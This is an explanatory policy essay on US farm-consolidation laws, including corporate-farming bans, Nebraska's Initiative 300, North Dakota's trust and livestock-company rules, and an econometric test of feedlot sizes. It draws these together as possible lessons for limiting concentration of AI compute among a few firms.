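# What Laws Against Farm Consolidation Teach About Limiting Concentration in AI

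## What is consolidation, and which parts of it can a law limit?

Farm consolidation is the shift of agricultural production from many small farms to fewer large ones. In the United States it has gone on for generations, and for about a century state legislatures, voters and Congress have passed laws meant to slow it. Some laws keep corporations out of farming. Others limit how much land one owner may irrigate with public water or how much subsidy one person may collect, or restrict meatpackers from owning the animals they will slaughter. Economists have measured the effects of several of these laws, farm businesses found ways around others, and courts struck down some of the strictest.

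Training the most capable AI models takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies can pay for it. A legislature that wanted to keep a few companies from controlling the technology might well adopt limits like those farm states have tried, restricting who may own the computers or how many one firm may hold. The question here is which findings about the farm laws carry over to such limits.

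People often mention consolidation alongside concentration and vertical integration, and they use all three terms loosely. Concentration is the share of a market, or of a key input, that its few largest firms hold. Vertical integration means one firm owns successive stages of production, such as raising hogs and slaughtering them. An industry can have one of the three without the others, and a law aimed at one may not limit the others.

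### Measuring consolidation

Average farm size is the obvious measure of consolidation, but a poor one. *The Transformation of U.S. Livestock Agriculture*, from the Economic Research Service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), illustrates this with fed cattle, the animals that feedlots fatten on grain before slaughter. In 2002, 105,978 farms sold 28.2 million fed cattle, an average of 266 each. But some 91,000 of those farms sold fewer than 100 head, while more than 20 million of the cattle came from farms that sold at least 5,000.

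USDA economists therefore use the production midpoint, the farm size at which half of output comes from larger farms and half from smaller ones. Some of their older reports call it the production locus. For fed cattle in 2002, the midpoint was 34,494 head, about 130 times the average farm size.

The midpoint is also barely affected by people who keep a few animals on the side. Of the 60,809 farms that had hogs at the end of 2022, 43,490 had fewer than 25, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *2022 Census of Agriculture*, the latest count of all US farms, which the department makes every five years. Together, those small farms held well under 1 percent of the hogs. If ten thousand of them gave up their pigs, the average size of a hog farm would rise by about a fifth, but the midpoint would hardly change.

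Hogs show the most dramatic change over the period in which several states were enforcing limits on corporate farming. In 1987 the midpoint was 1,200 head sold or removed in a year. It reached 1,880 in 1992, 11,000 in 1997 and 23,400 in 2002. MacDonald (2020), in *Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture Continues*, carried the series forward to 30,000 in 2007, 40,000 in 2012 and 51,300 in 2017, nearly 43 times the 1987 figure. Other kinds of livestock changed at very different rates, as some of the midpoints that MacDonald estimated from census records show:

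| Livestock | 1987 | 1997 | 2007 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hogs and pigs (sold or removed in the year) | 1,200 | 11,000 | 30,000 | 51,300 |
| Broilers, chickens for meat (sold or removed in the year) | 300,000 | 480,000 | 681,600 | 744,000 |
| Milk cows (in the herd) | 80 | 140 | 570 | 1,300 |
| Beef cows (in the herd) | 89 | 100 | 110 | 120 |

The 2022 census shows that hog farming is still consolidating, though more slowly. Operations with 5,000 or more head held 53 percent of the country's hogs in 2002, 73 percent in 2017 and 75 percent in 2022, according to the USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Hogs and Pigs*. Over those twenty years, the share on operations with fewer than 2,000 head fell from 25 percent to 5 percent. Farms that sold no more than 1,200 hogs produced half the national total in 1987, while farms that sold fewer than 1,000 produced less than 1 percent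 of it in 2022.

Part of the rise in the hog midpoint comes from farms specializing in one stage of a pig's life. In 1992 most market hogs came from farms that kept a pig from birth to slaughter weight. By 2004 such farms supplied only 18 percent of market hogs, and 77 percent came from specialists that bought young pigs and fattened them. A pig may now be sold as a weanling, again as a young feeder pig and again as a market hog, and each sale counts. Farms that keep pigs for only a few weeks can also sell more of them each year. In 2004 the midpoint was 60,000 pigs for farms that sold newly weaned pigs and 12,000 for farms that fattened them for slaughter. The twentyfold rise between 1987 and 2002 therefore overstates the growth of the typical farm. Farms did still grow. The average fattening operation went from 945 hogs a year in 1992 to 4,656 in 2004, and repeat sales don't affect the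 census shares of hogs on hand, which count each animal only once.

Livestock consolidation tends to come in bursts, and the hog midpoint rose almost sixfold in the five years after 1992. Crops changed more steadily. Farms with 2,000 or more acres of crops worked 15 percent of US cropland in 1987 and 41 percent in 2017, and their share rose at every census in between. On grazing land, the largest ranches lost some of their share to smaller ones. *Examining Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture* (MacDonald and Hoppe 2018) attributes most of the growth in farm size to technology. Bigger and more precise machinery lets one family work more acres, and indoor feeding lets it manage more animals. No comparable technology has yet changed the work of raising calves on pasture, which fits the nearly flat line for beef cows.

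### Large farms, few firms and linked stages

Beef is the clearest case of concentration without much consolidation on the farm. There were 729,046 US farms with beef cows in 2017, and the midpoint herd was only 120 cows. But four packers, the companies that slaughter livestock and sell the meat, handled 85 percent of steer and heifer slaughter in 2019, according to *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie, 2023).

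The companies that sell to farmers are concentrated too. In 2018–20, two companies supplied the seed for 72 percent of US corn acres and 66 percent of soybean acres. *Big Ag's Deep Roots* (Clapp 2025) traces the dominance of a few firms in machinery, fertilizer, seeds and pesticides back well over a century, when their customers were millions of small farms. A high market share does not show whether a firm can abuse its position. MacDonald and colleagues accept that concentrated buyers and sellers can move prices in their own favor, but note that a few firms may also dominate because they innovated or cut costs by building larger plants.

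Dairy farming consolidated without much vertical change. The midpoint herd grew from 80 cows in 1987 to 570 in 2007, while most farms kept marketing their milk through cooperatives. In the chicken business, by contrast, one company may direct nearly every step of the chain while the farms stay fairly small. Chicken companies own the hatcheries, feed mills and processing plants, deliver chicks and feed to farmers, and collect the birds five to nine weeks later. The farmer supplies the barns and labor and earns a fee. In 2006 a farm at the midpoint raised 600,000 birds and, at the average fee of 26 cents a bird, would have taken in about $156,000. The USDA Economic Research Service did not regard that as a large farm.

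Hog farming is consolidated in several ways. A growing share of it runs on production contracts, under which a farmer is paid a fee to raise a company's animals to its specifications. *The U.S. Hog Industry* (Gillespie, Raff and colleagues, 2026) found that contractors and their growers accounted for 50 percent of the hogs on US farms in 2002 and 65 percent in 2022. Some packers also own hog farms, and the four largest packers handled 67 percent of hog slaughter in 2019.

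Contracts make it hard to measure how concentrated hog production is. The census counts hogs on the farm where they are raised, whoever owns them, so a company reports only the animals on land it operates, and a grower with 6,000 hogs may own none of them. By that count, 7,636 farms sold 5,000 or more hogs in 2022, far too many for any one of them to dominate. But in the late 2000s, about 40 companies coordinated the production of 75 percent of the hogs that US farmers marketed. A law written for either the farms or the companies can miss the other group.

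Farm size is also distinct from corporate ownership. Family farms, where the main operator and relatives own most of the business, accounted for 99 percent of US farms and 89 percent of production in 2015. Even among farms with at least $5 million in sales, family farms produced 73 percent of the output. MacDonald and Hoppe conclude that consolidation has mostly moved production to larger family farms. Many Americans think of consolidation as corporations displacing families, and some of the laws are based on that view.

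### Four things a law can limit

A legislature cannot simply forbid consolidation, because no single act by a farmer amounts to it. It has to pick something that an official can check. American farm laws have picked four:

- Who owns. A corporate-farming law bars or limits farming or farmland ownership by corporations and similar entities, usually with an exemption for family ones.
- How much. Federal law capped the number of acres that one owner could irrigate with water from federal projects.
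- Which stages one firm combines. Iowa, for example, barred packers from owning hogs.
- How much public money flows. Congress has limited the crop subsidies that one person may collect in a year.

Corporate-farming laws restrict ownership by type of owner, regardless of farm size, so a corporation with fifty acres may break a law that a family with fifty thousand acres does not. Since families run most large farms, a law that exempts them does not limit most consolidation. SARE's *Prohibitions on Farmland Ownership and Leasing*, a guide from a USDA-funded sustainable-agriculture program, lists eight states with such laws: Iowa, Kansas, Minnesota, Missouri, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin. It also notes that a ban on owning land doesn't affect many farm companies, because an individual member usually holds the title. Corporate-farming laws overlap with some states' laws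 against foreign ownership of farmland, but they can also bind domestic companies, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Corporate Farming & Land Ownership Laws*.

A size cap applies to whoever holds the land, so officials need an attribution rule to decide whose total each acre counts toward when a farmer leases land, or when a husband, a wife and a family trust each hold a share. A lax rule can make the cap ineffective.

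Barring a packer from owning hogs is a form of structural separation, which forbids a firm at one stage of an industry from owning firms at another. The ban doesn't limit how large the packer can grow in slaughtering. Unless the ban also covers contracts, the packer may still be able to use them to direct farms.

A farmer who reaches a subsidy limit can keep buying land but collects no more subsidy for it, so the limit can slow consolidation only to the extent that subsidies were driving it. MacDonald and Hoppe give a reason to doubt that subsidies were the main cause. Federal commodity programs go mostly to field crops such as corn and wheat, yet fruit, vegetables, hogs and milk consolidated too. Between 1987 and 2012, the midpoint acreage rose for 53 of the 55 crops they examined. Subsidies could still have sped up consolidation in the crops that received them.

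None of the four directly limits concentration. Federal antitrust law does, but only partly, mainly by blocking or changing mergers that would reduce competition. Antitrust officials stopped or altered a few meatpacking mergers, but MacDonald and colleagues found that mergers played only a limited part in the industry's concentration. Most of it came from production moving to larger plants with lower costs.

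### The AI industry

AI has a supply chain too, and it starts with chips. Companies such as Nvidia design specialized processors for the huge volumes of arithmetic that AI requires, and very few manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Data centers house these chips by the thousands, with power and cooling. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute". Much of it belongs to cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which use some of it themselves and rent the rest to customers over the internet.

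Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the current highest level of capability. Training is an enormous calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and the developer then needs more compute to run the model for users. One firm sometimes owns several stages. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business and trains frontier models. Contracts and part-ownership also tie separate firms together, somewhat as production contracts tie hog growers to the companies that own the pigs. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and supplied it with compute, and Amazon and Google have done the same with Anthropic.

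Farming and AI also differ in ways that could make findings about farm laws useless for AI. Farming began with millions of owners, and the farm laws tried to keep it that way, whereas frontier AI has had few firms from the start. Farmland stays where it is, but an AI developer can rent compute in another state or country. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost, unlike land or livestock. Later sections use evidence from both industries to test how much each difference matters.

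## What did state corporate-farming laws forbid, and whom did they exempt?

Farm foreclosures led to the first corporate-farming laws. During the Depression, low prices forced many farmers to borrow against their land and then kept them from repaying. Many of the lenders who took over their farms were corporations. Kansas enacted the first ban in 1931, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains' *Anti-Corporate Farming Laws*, and North Dakota's voters adopted theirs on June 29, 1932, by 114,496 votes to 85,932. Espeseth (1982), in *North Dakota's Corporate Farming Statute*, found no legislative record of the reasons for the North Dakota measure, and the foreclosure explanation comes from later legal writers.

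North Dakota's 1932 initiative, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Corporation Farming and Agriculture Prohibition Initiative (1932)*, barred all corporations from farming except cooperatives in which at least 75 percent of the members were farmers. It also barred corporations from holding more real estate than their business needed. Companies that already owned surplus land had ten years to sell it, as did lenders that later foreclosed on farms. If a company missed the deadline, the county could take the land, auction it and pay the company what was left after costs.

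The ban affected more than banks. In 1945 the US Supreme Court let North Dakota force a Minnesota hospital to sell farmland that it had taken in settlement of a mortgage debt and was renting to farmers. The ban also applied to farmers. When a group of them tried to form a farming corporation, the secretary of state refused to register it, and the state's supreme court upheld the refusal in 1971.

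North Dakotans defended this strict version for decades. In 1968, 76 percent of voters rejected a law that would have allowed farm corporations with up to ten shareholders. In 1974, 64 percent voted against an exemption for families, and in 1979 the governor vetoed another. The legislature passed a family exemption in 1981, nobody forced a referendum, and farm families could incorporate. The bill's supporters said incorporation would raise farmers' returns and help preserve the family farm.

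### Why the laws spread

Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin adopted corporate-farming laws in the 1970s, as more farms were incorporating. *Corporate Farming* (Krause, 1983) reported that the number of incorporated farms nationwide rose by 140 percent between 1969 and 1978. Most belonged to families who wanted to pay the lower corporate tax rates, and nonfamily farms accounted for only 7 percent of farm sales in 1978. An earlier USDA study, *State Regulation of Corporate Farming* (Edmondson and Krause), suggested that the laws might be premature because corporations with more than ten shareholders accounted for just 5 percent of sales.

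National averages could hide a larger corporate presence in one state or one kind of farming. Thompson's *Anti-Corporate Farming Laws as Environmental Policy* reports that corporate operations held about 20 percent of Nebraska's sows by 1979. National Farms was planning to sell another 365,000 hogs a year, equal to 6 percent of the state's production. Thompson also estimated that nonfamily corporations owned 1.5 million acres, including large holdings by two life insurers, Prudential and Northwestern Mutual. These figures come from an advocate, as Thompson was a consultant to the Center for Rural Affairs, a Nebraska group that supported the restrictions.

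A law that bars some buyers from farmland lowers the price farmers can get for their own land. Laband (1984), in *Restriction of Farm Ownership as Rent-seeking Behavior*, acknowledged this cost in a study of limits on foreign buyers, but argued that farmers still had a sound economic reason to want the limits, because many needed to buy more land at high prices. Economists call it rent-seeking when a group uses the law to raise its own income in this way. Events in Nebraska are consistent with Laband's argument. Before the 1982 vote, local farmers were bidding for land against Prudential, the Omaha National Bank and others, and some could not compete, according to Nebraska Studies' *No Corporate Farms*.

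Monopoly was a concern as well as land prices. Agricultural Policy Review's *Corporate and Foreign Land Ownership in Iowa* traces Iowa's 1975 law to earlier ones in Minnesota and other Midwestern states, drawing on Knoeber's *Explaining State Bans on Corporate Farming* (1997). It describes the aim as preventing monopolistic practices that could harm family farmers, such as one company controlling both production and processing. Minnesota's statute gives a broader purpose, to "encourage and protect the family farm as a basic economic unit".

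Several attempts to pass a statute failed in Nebraska's legislature. Supporters then collected signatures for a constitutional amendment, Initiative 300, and voters approved it in November 1982 by 290,377 to 234,555.

South Dakota passed a corporate-farming statute in 1974, but a 1989 opinion from its attorney general left a large gap by holding that the law applied to a hog company only if it carried out all three stages of production: breeding, farrowing (the birth of the piglets) and raising. Murphy Farms and Tyson Foods, two large hog companies, then began signing up South Dakota farmers to raise hogs for them. Campaigners collected more than 35,000 signatures, and in 1998 voters adopted Amendment E. It followed Nebraska's text but added an exemption for cooperatives that were mostly owned by farmers who worked their own farms and whose members bought crops or livestock from the cooperative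 or sold to it. According to Pietila's law review note on the amendment, the campaign left many young farmers torn between financing they badly needed and a traditional way of life.

### Initiative 300, clause by clause

Because voters put Initiative 300 in Nebraska's constitution, the legislature could add restrictions but not weaken it. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which favors such laws, published the full text and called the measure the toughest in the country.

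The ban covered corporations and "syndicates", meaning limited partnerships. It treated any partnership with a corporate partner as a corporation. Ordinary general partnerships stayed legal because their partners are personally liable for the farm's debts. Thompson described the purpose as stopping nonfamily owners from using a legal entity to avoid personal liability and gain tax advantages. A rich individual could still buy any amount of land.

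The barred entities could not hold any interest in farmland or "engage in farming or ranching", which the text defined to include "the ownership, keeping or feeding of animals". Because owning animals counted as farming, a company could not avoid the ban by placing its cattle in someone else's feedlot or its hogs in a contract grower's barn. The amendment did allow companies to buy livestock for slaughter, resell animals within two weeks of buying them and trade livestock futures, so packers could still do their ordinary business.

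A family corporation was exempt if it met these conditions:

- Relatives held a majority of the voting stock. They could be as distant as first cousins, and spouses and family trusts counted too.
- At least one of those relatives lived on the farm or took an active part in its daily labor and management.
- No shareholder was a foreign citizen living abroad.
- No shareholder was a corporation or partnership, unless all of its own owners were relatives.

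There was no limit on acres or animals. Unrelated people could also hold just under half the votes if they invested as individuals. A family corporation that stopped meeting the conditions had fifty years to meet them again or dissolve, as long as relatives kept the majority of the stock and the corporation did not add land.

The amendment also let corporations raise poultry, grow seed, nursery plants or sod, and lease land to grow alfalfa for processing. It exempted nonprofits and tribal corporations. A lender could take a farm to collect a debt but had to sell it within five years. Until then, the lender could only lease it to a family farm or another owner the amendment allowed.

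Nebraska treated companies already farming more generously than North Dakota had in 1932. Its grandfather clause let a corporation keep any land it owned, leased or had contracted to buy on the effective date, as long as it held that land continuously. The corporation could also add land if pollution rules required more. The clause set no limit on how many animals a company could keep on the land. National Farms, whose expansion had helped prompt the campaign, kept operating under this clause. Its neighbors later sued it four times for nuisance and won more than $800,000 in damages.

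Nebraska's secretary of state had to watch for violations and report them to the attorney general, who had to sue. A corporation that lost had two years to sell the land before the state took it. If either official failed to act, any Nebraska citizen could go to court instead. Supporters of the law did so, and by 1998 one of their suits against a nonfamily corporation had reached the state's supreme court.

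### Looser laws

Most other states started from a similar ban and then exempted far more. Missouri's 1975 law has twelve exceptions, according to *Anticorporate Farming Legislation* (Chester, 2004), and it let existing corporate farms continue. Its family exemption requires relatives to make up at least half of the shareholders and hold at least half of the voting stock. A separate exemption for the "authorized farm corporation" requires no family ties, only that the shareholders be individual people and that the company earn at least two-thirds of its income from farming. Several other states have a similar category, often with a limit on the number of shareholders.

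Later amendments sometimes made the exceptions very specific. In 1993 Missouri's legislature exempted corporate hog production in counties "of the third classification" that had a township form of government and between 3,000 and 4,000 inhabitants, a description that probably fit few counties.

Minnesota let a corporation raise hogs and beef cattle if it earned 80 percent of its revenue from agriculture, as *Compromise Results in Ineffective Corporate Farming Legislation* (2006) explains. A meatpacker would fail that test because it earns most of its money from meat, but a large company that only farmed could pass. Kansas let its counties decide whether to allow corporate hog and dairy farms, and more than twenty voted against corporate farming, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. Oklahoma allowed corporate hog and dairy farms throughout the state, and nearly every state with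 a ban exempted poultry.

North Dakota's family rule, which dates from 1981, is stricter than Nebraska's was in some ways and looser in others. The North Dakota Century Code's *Corporate or Limited Liability Company Farming* allows a family company no more than fifteen shareholders, who must all be related but can be second cousins. At least 65 percent of the company's gross income has to come from farming, and no more than 20 percent can come from rent, dividends and similar sources. Officers and directors have to help run the farm, but they can manage it from elsewhere. North Dakota's definition of farming excludes contracts under which a processor supplies grain, harvesting or other services to a farm, whereas Nebraska counted a company as farming whenever it owned the animals.

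*Compromise Results in Ineffective Corporate Farming Legislation* attributes the exemptions to farmers as well as agribusiness. Farmers want to rent out their land when they retire and leave it to children who have moved away. Both arrangements produce absentee owners, so a strict ban on absentee ownership would hurt the families the laws were meant to protect. The article argues that legislatures probably could not have passed these laws without such compromises, but that the compromises made the laws ineffective. It makes an exception for bans on packers farming directly, which worked in the sectors they covered. Billings (1982) had reached a similar view in *The Family Farm*, blaming both the exemptions and the techniques companies used to avoid the laws.

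### Leasing and the Red River Trust

Under these laws, the simplest way for an outsider to own farmland is to buy it and rent it to a local farmer. North Dakota bars corporations from doing this but allows some trusts. A trust is an arrangement in which a trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. Under the state's code, a trust that benefits an individual or a group of relatives may own farmland if it leases the land to an individual farmer, a partnership or a qualifying family company.

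A 2021 purchase tested the exemption. The Red River Trust paid $13.5 million for about 2,000 acres in northeastern North Dakota and leased the land back to the sellers, a family of potato growers named Campbell, who went on farming it. In June 2022, a reporter for the farm newspaper Agweek found that the trustee, Peter Headley, shared a Kansas business address with Cottonwood Ag, a company that manages farm investments for the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Gates owned about 269,000 acres across the country and was considered its largest private owner of farmland.

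On June 21 the office of the attorney general, Drew Wrigley, sent the trust a letter asking how the purchase complied with the law. Wrigley said the office sent such letters "as a matter of course", according to Fox Business' *North Dakota farmland sale tied to Bill Gates gets legal approval*. The trust's lawyer replied by email on June 24 that the trust was for the benefit of an individual. The office closed its inquiry on June 29 after finding the purchase legal because the trust was leasing the land back to farmers, according to the Associated Press' *State Clears Farmland Purchase Tied to Gates*.

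Sarah Vogel, a lawyer and former state agriculture commissioner who supports the ban, then requested the office's records. They showed that it had closed the case without seeing the trust document, as she describes in *Why, Oh Why, Has Attorney General Drew Wrigley Been So Lame*. In early August a deputy attorney general had emailed the trust's lawyers three options, which Vogel (2022) published in *The Soul of North Dakota*. They could show the relevant provision at their own office, send it in, or have the inquiry reopened. The office eventually received a short certificate, dated August 10, in which Headley declared that the trust was created in 2005, was governed by Washington State law and had William H. Gates III as its only beneficiary.

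If the certificate is accurate, the purchase appears to fit the wording of the exemption. Vogel was not satisfied, because some trusts in Washington State are business entities that protect investors much as a corporation does, and the certificate does not show which kind this one is. She suspected that the trust was a front for Cascade Investment, the company that manages Gates's fortune. The records she obtained neither prove this nor show that the state ruled it out.

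A thorough inquiry might have led to the same outcome. North Dakota's law does not stop a wealthy person from buying farmland, so Gates could have bought the Campbells' land in his own name. The trust mattered because it kept his name off the deeds.

North Dakota lets any adult resident of a county where a company holds land illegally sue the company, but the loser has to pay the winner's legal costs. Vogel said that, as far as she knew, nobody had ever used this right, because a farmer who lost could end up paying a billionaire's lawyers. She proposed that each side pay its own costs, or that a company found in violation pay the challenger's.

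State officials make routine checks. Each year the attorney general must ask at least 5 percent of the companies authorized to farm for evidence that they comply, such as share records, leases and birth certificates. The tax commissioner compares at least 5 percent of farm companies' tax returns with their annual reports. County recorders must send the attorney general every deed that transfers farmland to a corporation or limited liability company, but the code doesn't require this for deeds to trusts.

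Iowa has a corporate-farming law, but survey data show that trusts' share of the state's farmland rose from 8 percent in 2002 to 23 percent in 2022. The share held by limited liability companies (LLCs) rose from 1 percent to 9 percent, while corporations' share fell from 7 percent to 6 percent. Families use trusts to pass on land and LLCs to limit their liability, so these figures are not evidence of evasion. But a rule aimed at corporations alone would cover little of the land now held through legal entities.

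### What the laws say now

Courts have since struck down the strictest measures, including Nebraska's and South Dakota's amendments, and North Dakota has loosened its law after a failed first attempt. In 2015 the governor signed a bill that would have let domestic corporations own dairy and hog farms. The North Dakota Farmers Union forced a referendum, and in June 2016, 76 percent of voters rejected the bill.

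The version that passed in 2023, House Bill 1371, was much narrower. CSG Midwest's *In demand* (2024) reports that its sponsor, Representative Paul Thomas, argued that the old law kept four or so farmers from pooling their money to build a livestock facility for someone else to run. Many traditional lenders avoided livestock, he said, because it takes so much capital. The state's agriculture commissioner, Doug Goehring, said livestock brought in 16 to 18 percent of North Dakota's farm receipts, compared with 40 to 50 percent in neighboring states. The House passed the bill 72 to 20 and the Senate 41 to 5, according to the North Dakota Governor's Office's *Burgum signs bill modernizing state law*. Agri-Pulse's *North Dakota aims to attract more livestock operations* reported that the Farmers Union stayed neutral after legislators amended the bill to meet several of its concerns.

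The law created a new kind of company for feeding cattle and for raising hogs, poultry or dairy cows. It may have up to ten owners, who don't have to be related. In a corporation, working farmers or family farm companies must hold at least 75 percent of the shares. In a limited liability company they need only 51 percent, so outside investors can own up to 49 percent instead of 25.

Each of the new companies may also own or lease no more than 160 acres, and may not grow crops or graze animals on that land. To stop investors from getting around the cap by forming several companies, the law counts an owner's direct and indirect interests in other livestock companies and limits the combined holdings to 640 acres, enough for four companies of the maximum size. Land that an owner farms separately does not count toward this limit. The law does not cap the number of animals, and indoor barns can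 hold a great many on 160 acres.

Other provisions are meant to stop investors from using a livestock company just to hold land. A company that plans mainly to run a feeding operation must start building within a year of getting the land and be fully operating within six years. Any livestock company that is inactive for three consecutive years must sell its land. The legislature amended the chapter again in March 2025, including the subsections that define farming and set citizenship rules for the new companies' owners (FastDemocracy, *SB 2150*, 2025).

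Much of the recent legislation elsewhere concerns foreign buyers. In 2023, after a Chinese firm's purchase of land near a US air base caused a public outcry, North Dakota barred governments and businesses of six designated countries from owning property in the state. About twenty states limit foreign land ownership in some form, according to *Trading Acres*, a Yale Law Journal article, and legislators have introduced many bills to extend the limits. In *State Laws Relating to the Ownership of U.S. Agricultural Land*, Schian (1984) had already counted thirty states with some restriction on foreign owners, twice the number that restricted business entities. Unlike corporate-farming laws, limits on foreign buyers leave American insurers and investment funds free to buy farmland.

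*Saving the American Dream*, a note in the Columbia Law Review, proposes that states use corporate-farming laws as a model for barring corporations from renting out single-family homes.

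## Did the laws slow the growth of large farms?

Many supporters of corporate-farming laws hoped that keeping corporations out of farming would also keep farms small. Economists have rarely tested this directly. The best test, of Nebraska's cattle feedlots, found no sign that the state's law slowed the shift to larger feedlots.

From November 1982 until federal courts struck it down in 2005 and 2006, Initiative 300 barred nonfamily corporations and limited partnerships from feeding cattle in Nebraska unless they were already in business. Colorado, Kansas and Texas did not restrict corporate investment in cattle feeding, although Kansas had a corporate-farming law that did not cover feedlots. *Cattle Feeding, 1962-89* (Krause 1991) reports that these four states marketed over 70 percent of the cattle fed in the 13 main feeding states in 1989.

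Schroeter, Azzam and Aiken (2006), in *Anti-Corporate Farming Laws and Industry Structure*, compared how feedlot sizes changed in Nebraska and in the other three states. Figures from Nebraska alone would have been hard to interpret, because the law took effect during a farm crisis that could have changed feedlot sizes on its own. The crisis began in the late 1970s and deepened in the 1980s (Nebraska Studies, *Did I-300 Work?*).

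Opponents of the law argued that corporations might find it easier to raise capital, so banning them could keep efficient, large feedlots from developing. Some predicted that large beef businesses would move to other states, according to Nebraska Studies.

### The feedlot test

The researchers sorted feedlots into seven classes by capacity: fewer than 1,000 cattle, 1,000 to 1,999, 2,000 to 3,999, 4,000 to 7,999, 8,000 to 15,999, 16,000 to 31,999, and 32,000 or more. They then tracked how the share of each state's feedlots in each class changed from year to year.

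Azzam (2002) reported in *Initiative 300 and the Structure of Nebraska's Cattle Feeding Industry* that the share of Nebraska's feedlots with room for fewer than 1,000 cattle fell from 97 percent in 1980 to 86.6 percent in 2000, or about 0.6 percent a year. Much of the lost share went to feedlots with room for 1,000 to 3,999 cattle, which grew from about 3 percent of the total to nearly 9 percent. The other three states changed similarly, although their figures ended in 1995.

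Similar trends are not enough to show that the law had no effect, since other influences on feedlot size may have differed between the states. To separate the law from those influences, the researchers needed a model of how feedlots move between size classes. They used a Markov chain, in which next year's shares depend only on this year's shares and a grid of probabilities, called a transition matrix:

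s(t+1) = s(t) × P

Here s(t) is the list of the seven classes' shares in year t. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix P is the probability that a feedlot in class i this year will be in class j next year. Each row adds up to 1 because every feedlot will be in one of the seven classes next year.

A simplified version with only two classes shows how the arithmetic works. These probabilities reproduce the overall change in Nebraska:

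| Size this year | Chance of holding under 1,000 head next year | Chance of holding 1,000 head or more next year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 head | 99.435% | 0.565% |
| 1,000 head or more | 0% | 100% |

If 97 percent of feedlots are small at the start and that share is multiplied by 0.99435 each year, 96.45 percent are small after one year and 86.6 percent after twenty.

If Initiative 300 held back large feedlots, the chance of a Nebraska feedlot moving up a size class should have dropped after 1982 relative to other states. A model with one fixed matrix of transition probabilities cannot show such a drop. It is useful for extending a trend, but as Smith's *A Conditional Approach to Projecting Farm Structure* points out, it leaves no room for outside causes to change the trend. The test therefore has to let the probabilities change and compare Nebraska with the other states, before and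 after the law, while controlling for other factors that could have affected feedlot sizes.

Schroeter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Nebraska and the other states. Azzam wrote that the result would discourage anyone who had hoped the law would preserve small feedlots. But it might encourage people who didn't mind large feedlots as long as families owned them, because it suggested that a state could regulate ownership without holding back large, efficient operations. If large feedlots do cost less to run, the result was also good news for consumers worried about beef prices.

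### How large an effect could the test have missed?

Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there was none. Azzam's summary gives no margin of error, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of which effects would have been easy or hard to detect.

If the law had halved the rate at which small feedlots were losing share, then without it they would have made up about 78 percent of Nebraska's total in 2000 instead of 86.6 percent. That gap of more than eight percentage points would probably have stood out against the other states. If the law had slowed the decline by a quarter, the gap would have been about three points. A slowdown of a tenth would have produced a gap of one point, which would be very easy to miss.

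Estimates of the individual probabilities are also likely to be imprecise because there is so little data. A matrix for seven classes has 49 entries. Each row has to add up to 1, which leaves 42 separate probabilities to estimate unless the model restricts them, for example by ruling out jumps of several classes in one year. Nebraska's figures cover only 18 annual changes after the law passed, and the other states' figures cover 13. Each annual change supplies six independent numbers, because the seventh share follows from the rest. Small changes in the probabilities would therefore be hard to tell from chance.

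Another difficulty is that small feedlots can lose share without any feedlot growing. If a state had 970 small feedlots and 30 large ones, and 776 of the small ones closed while the large ones stayed as they were, small feedlots would make up 86.6 percent of those left, the same figure as Nebraska's in 2000. Closures on that scale did happen. Krause counted about 164,000 feedlots in the 13 states in 1962 and about 47,000 in 1989. Many of Nebraska's small feeders may simply have quit, and a ban on corporations could have prevented this only if corporate competition drove them out.

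The test's most serious limitation is that it counted feedlots, while most of the cattle were in a few very large ones. In 1989, 79 feedlots finished almost a third of the cattle in Krause's 13 states, an average of nearly 97,000 animals each. Over two-thirds of the cattle were finished by 391 feedlots, less than 1 percent of the total. The other 46,000 or so feedlots averaged about 165 cattle each.

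Initiative 300 could have kept a few giant feedlots out of Nebraska with almost no effect on the proportions in the seven classes. In a state with 5,000 feedlots, ten more of the largest kind would raise the share of large feedlots by only 0.2 percentage points, yet those ten could market over 900,000 cattle a year. The top class also has no upper limit, so a feedlot that expanded from 32,000 head to 100,000 would stay in the same class.

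The study is therefore good evidence that the law did little to preserve small feedlots as a group, but weaker evidence about how many of Nebraska's cattle ended up in the very largest ones. The production midpoint would have been a better measure of that.

### Why the law may have made no difference

The researchers suggested three possible reasons for the result: the investment that Nebraska barred might have been unattractive anyway, existing corporate feedlots were exempt, and family corporations could still raise money from outsiders.

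It seems unlikely that corporations weren't interested in feeding cattle. Azzam also doubted this explanation, because anecdotal evidence suggested that nonfamily corporations had a major role in other states. Nationally, the nonfamily corporations that did farm tended to do so on a large scale. *Agricultural Industrialization, Anticorporate Farming Laws, and Rural Community Welfare* (Lyson and Welsh 2005) reports that those with more than ten stockholders operated 1,075 US farms in 2002, with average sales of over $5 million, compared with $670,000 for family farm corporations.

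Lyson and Welsh add that people would be irrational to fight over these laws if the laws had no relevant effects. The Nebraska Livestock Feeders Association, for instance, was one of the first farm groups to lobby for changing or repealing Initiative 300. But the fight shows only that both sides expected the law to matter, and both could have been wrong about how much.

More recent evidence is mixed. In August 2026 Inside Climate News described a feedlot in Dundy County, Nebraska, that is being built by Blackshirt Feeders, a limited partnership founded by three investors based in Canada. Construction began in 2023, and the site already has 95,000 cattle. The county has approved 200,000, which would make it the largest single-site feedlot in the country. Initiative 300 would probably have prohibited this form of ownership. In North Dakota, the 2023 law that let unrelated investors put more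 money into livestock companies has drawn interest but little activity. Only two operations had registered when the Minot Daily News reported on it, and the state's agriculture commissioner, Doug Goehring, said investors still found the rules too cumbersome. These cases suggest that investors' decisions depend a lot on the details of the law and on the location.

The exemption for existing feedlots is a more convincing explanation, at least for the early years. Azzam thought many of Nebraska's feedlots probably belonged to corporations that were already operating in November 1982. These corporations could not acquire more land, but some may have expanded on land they already had.

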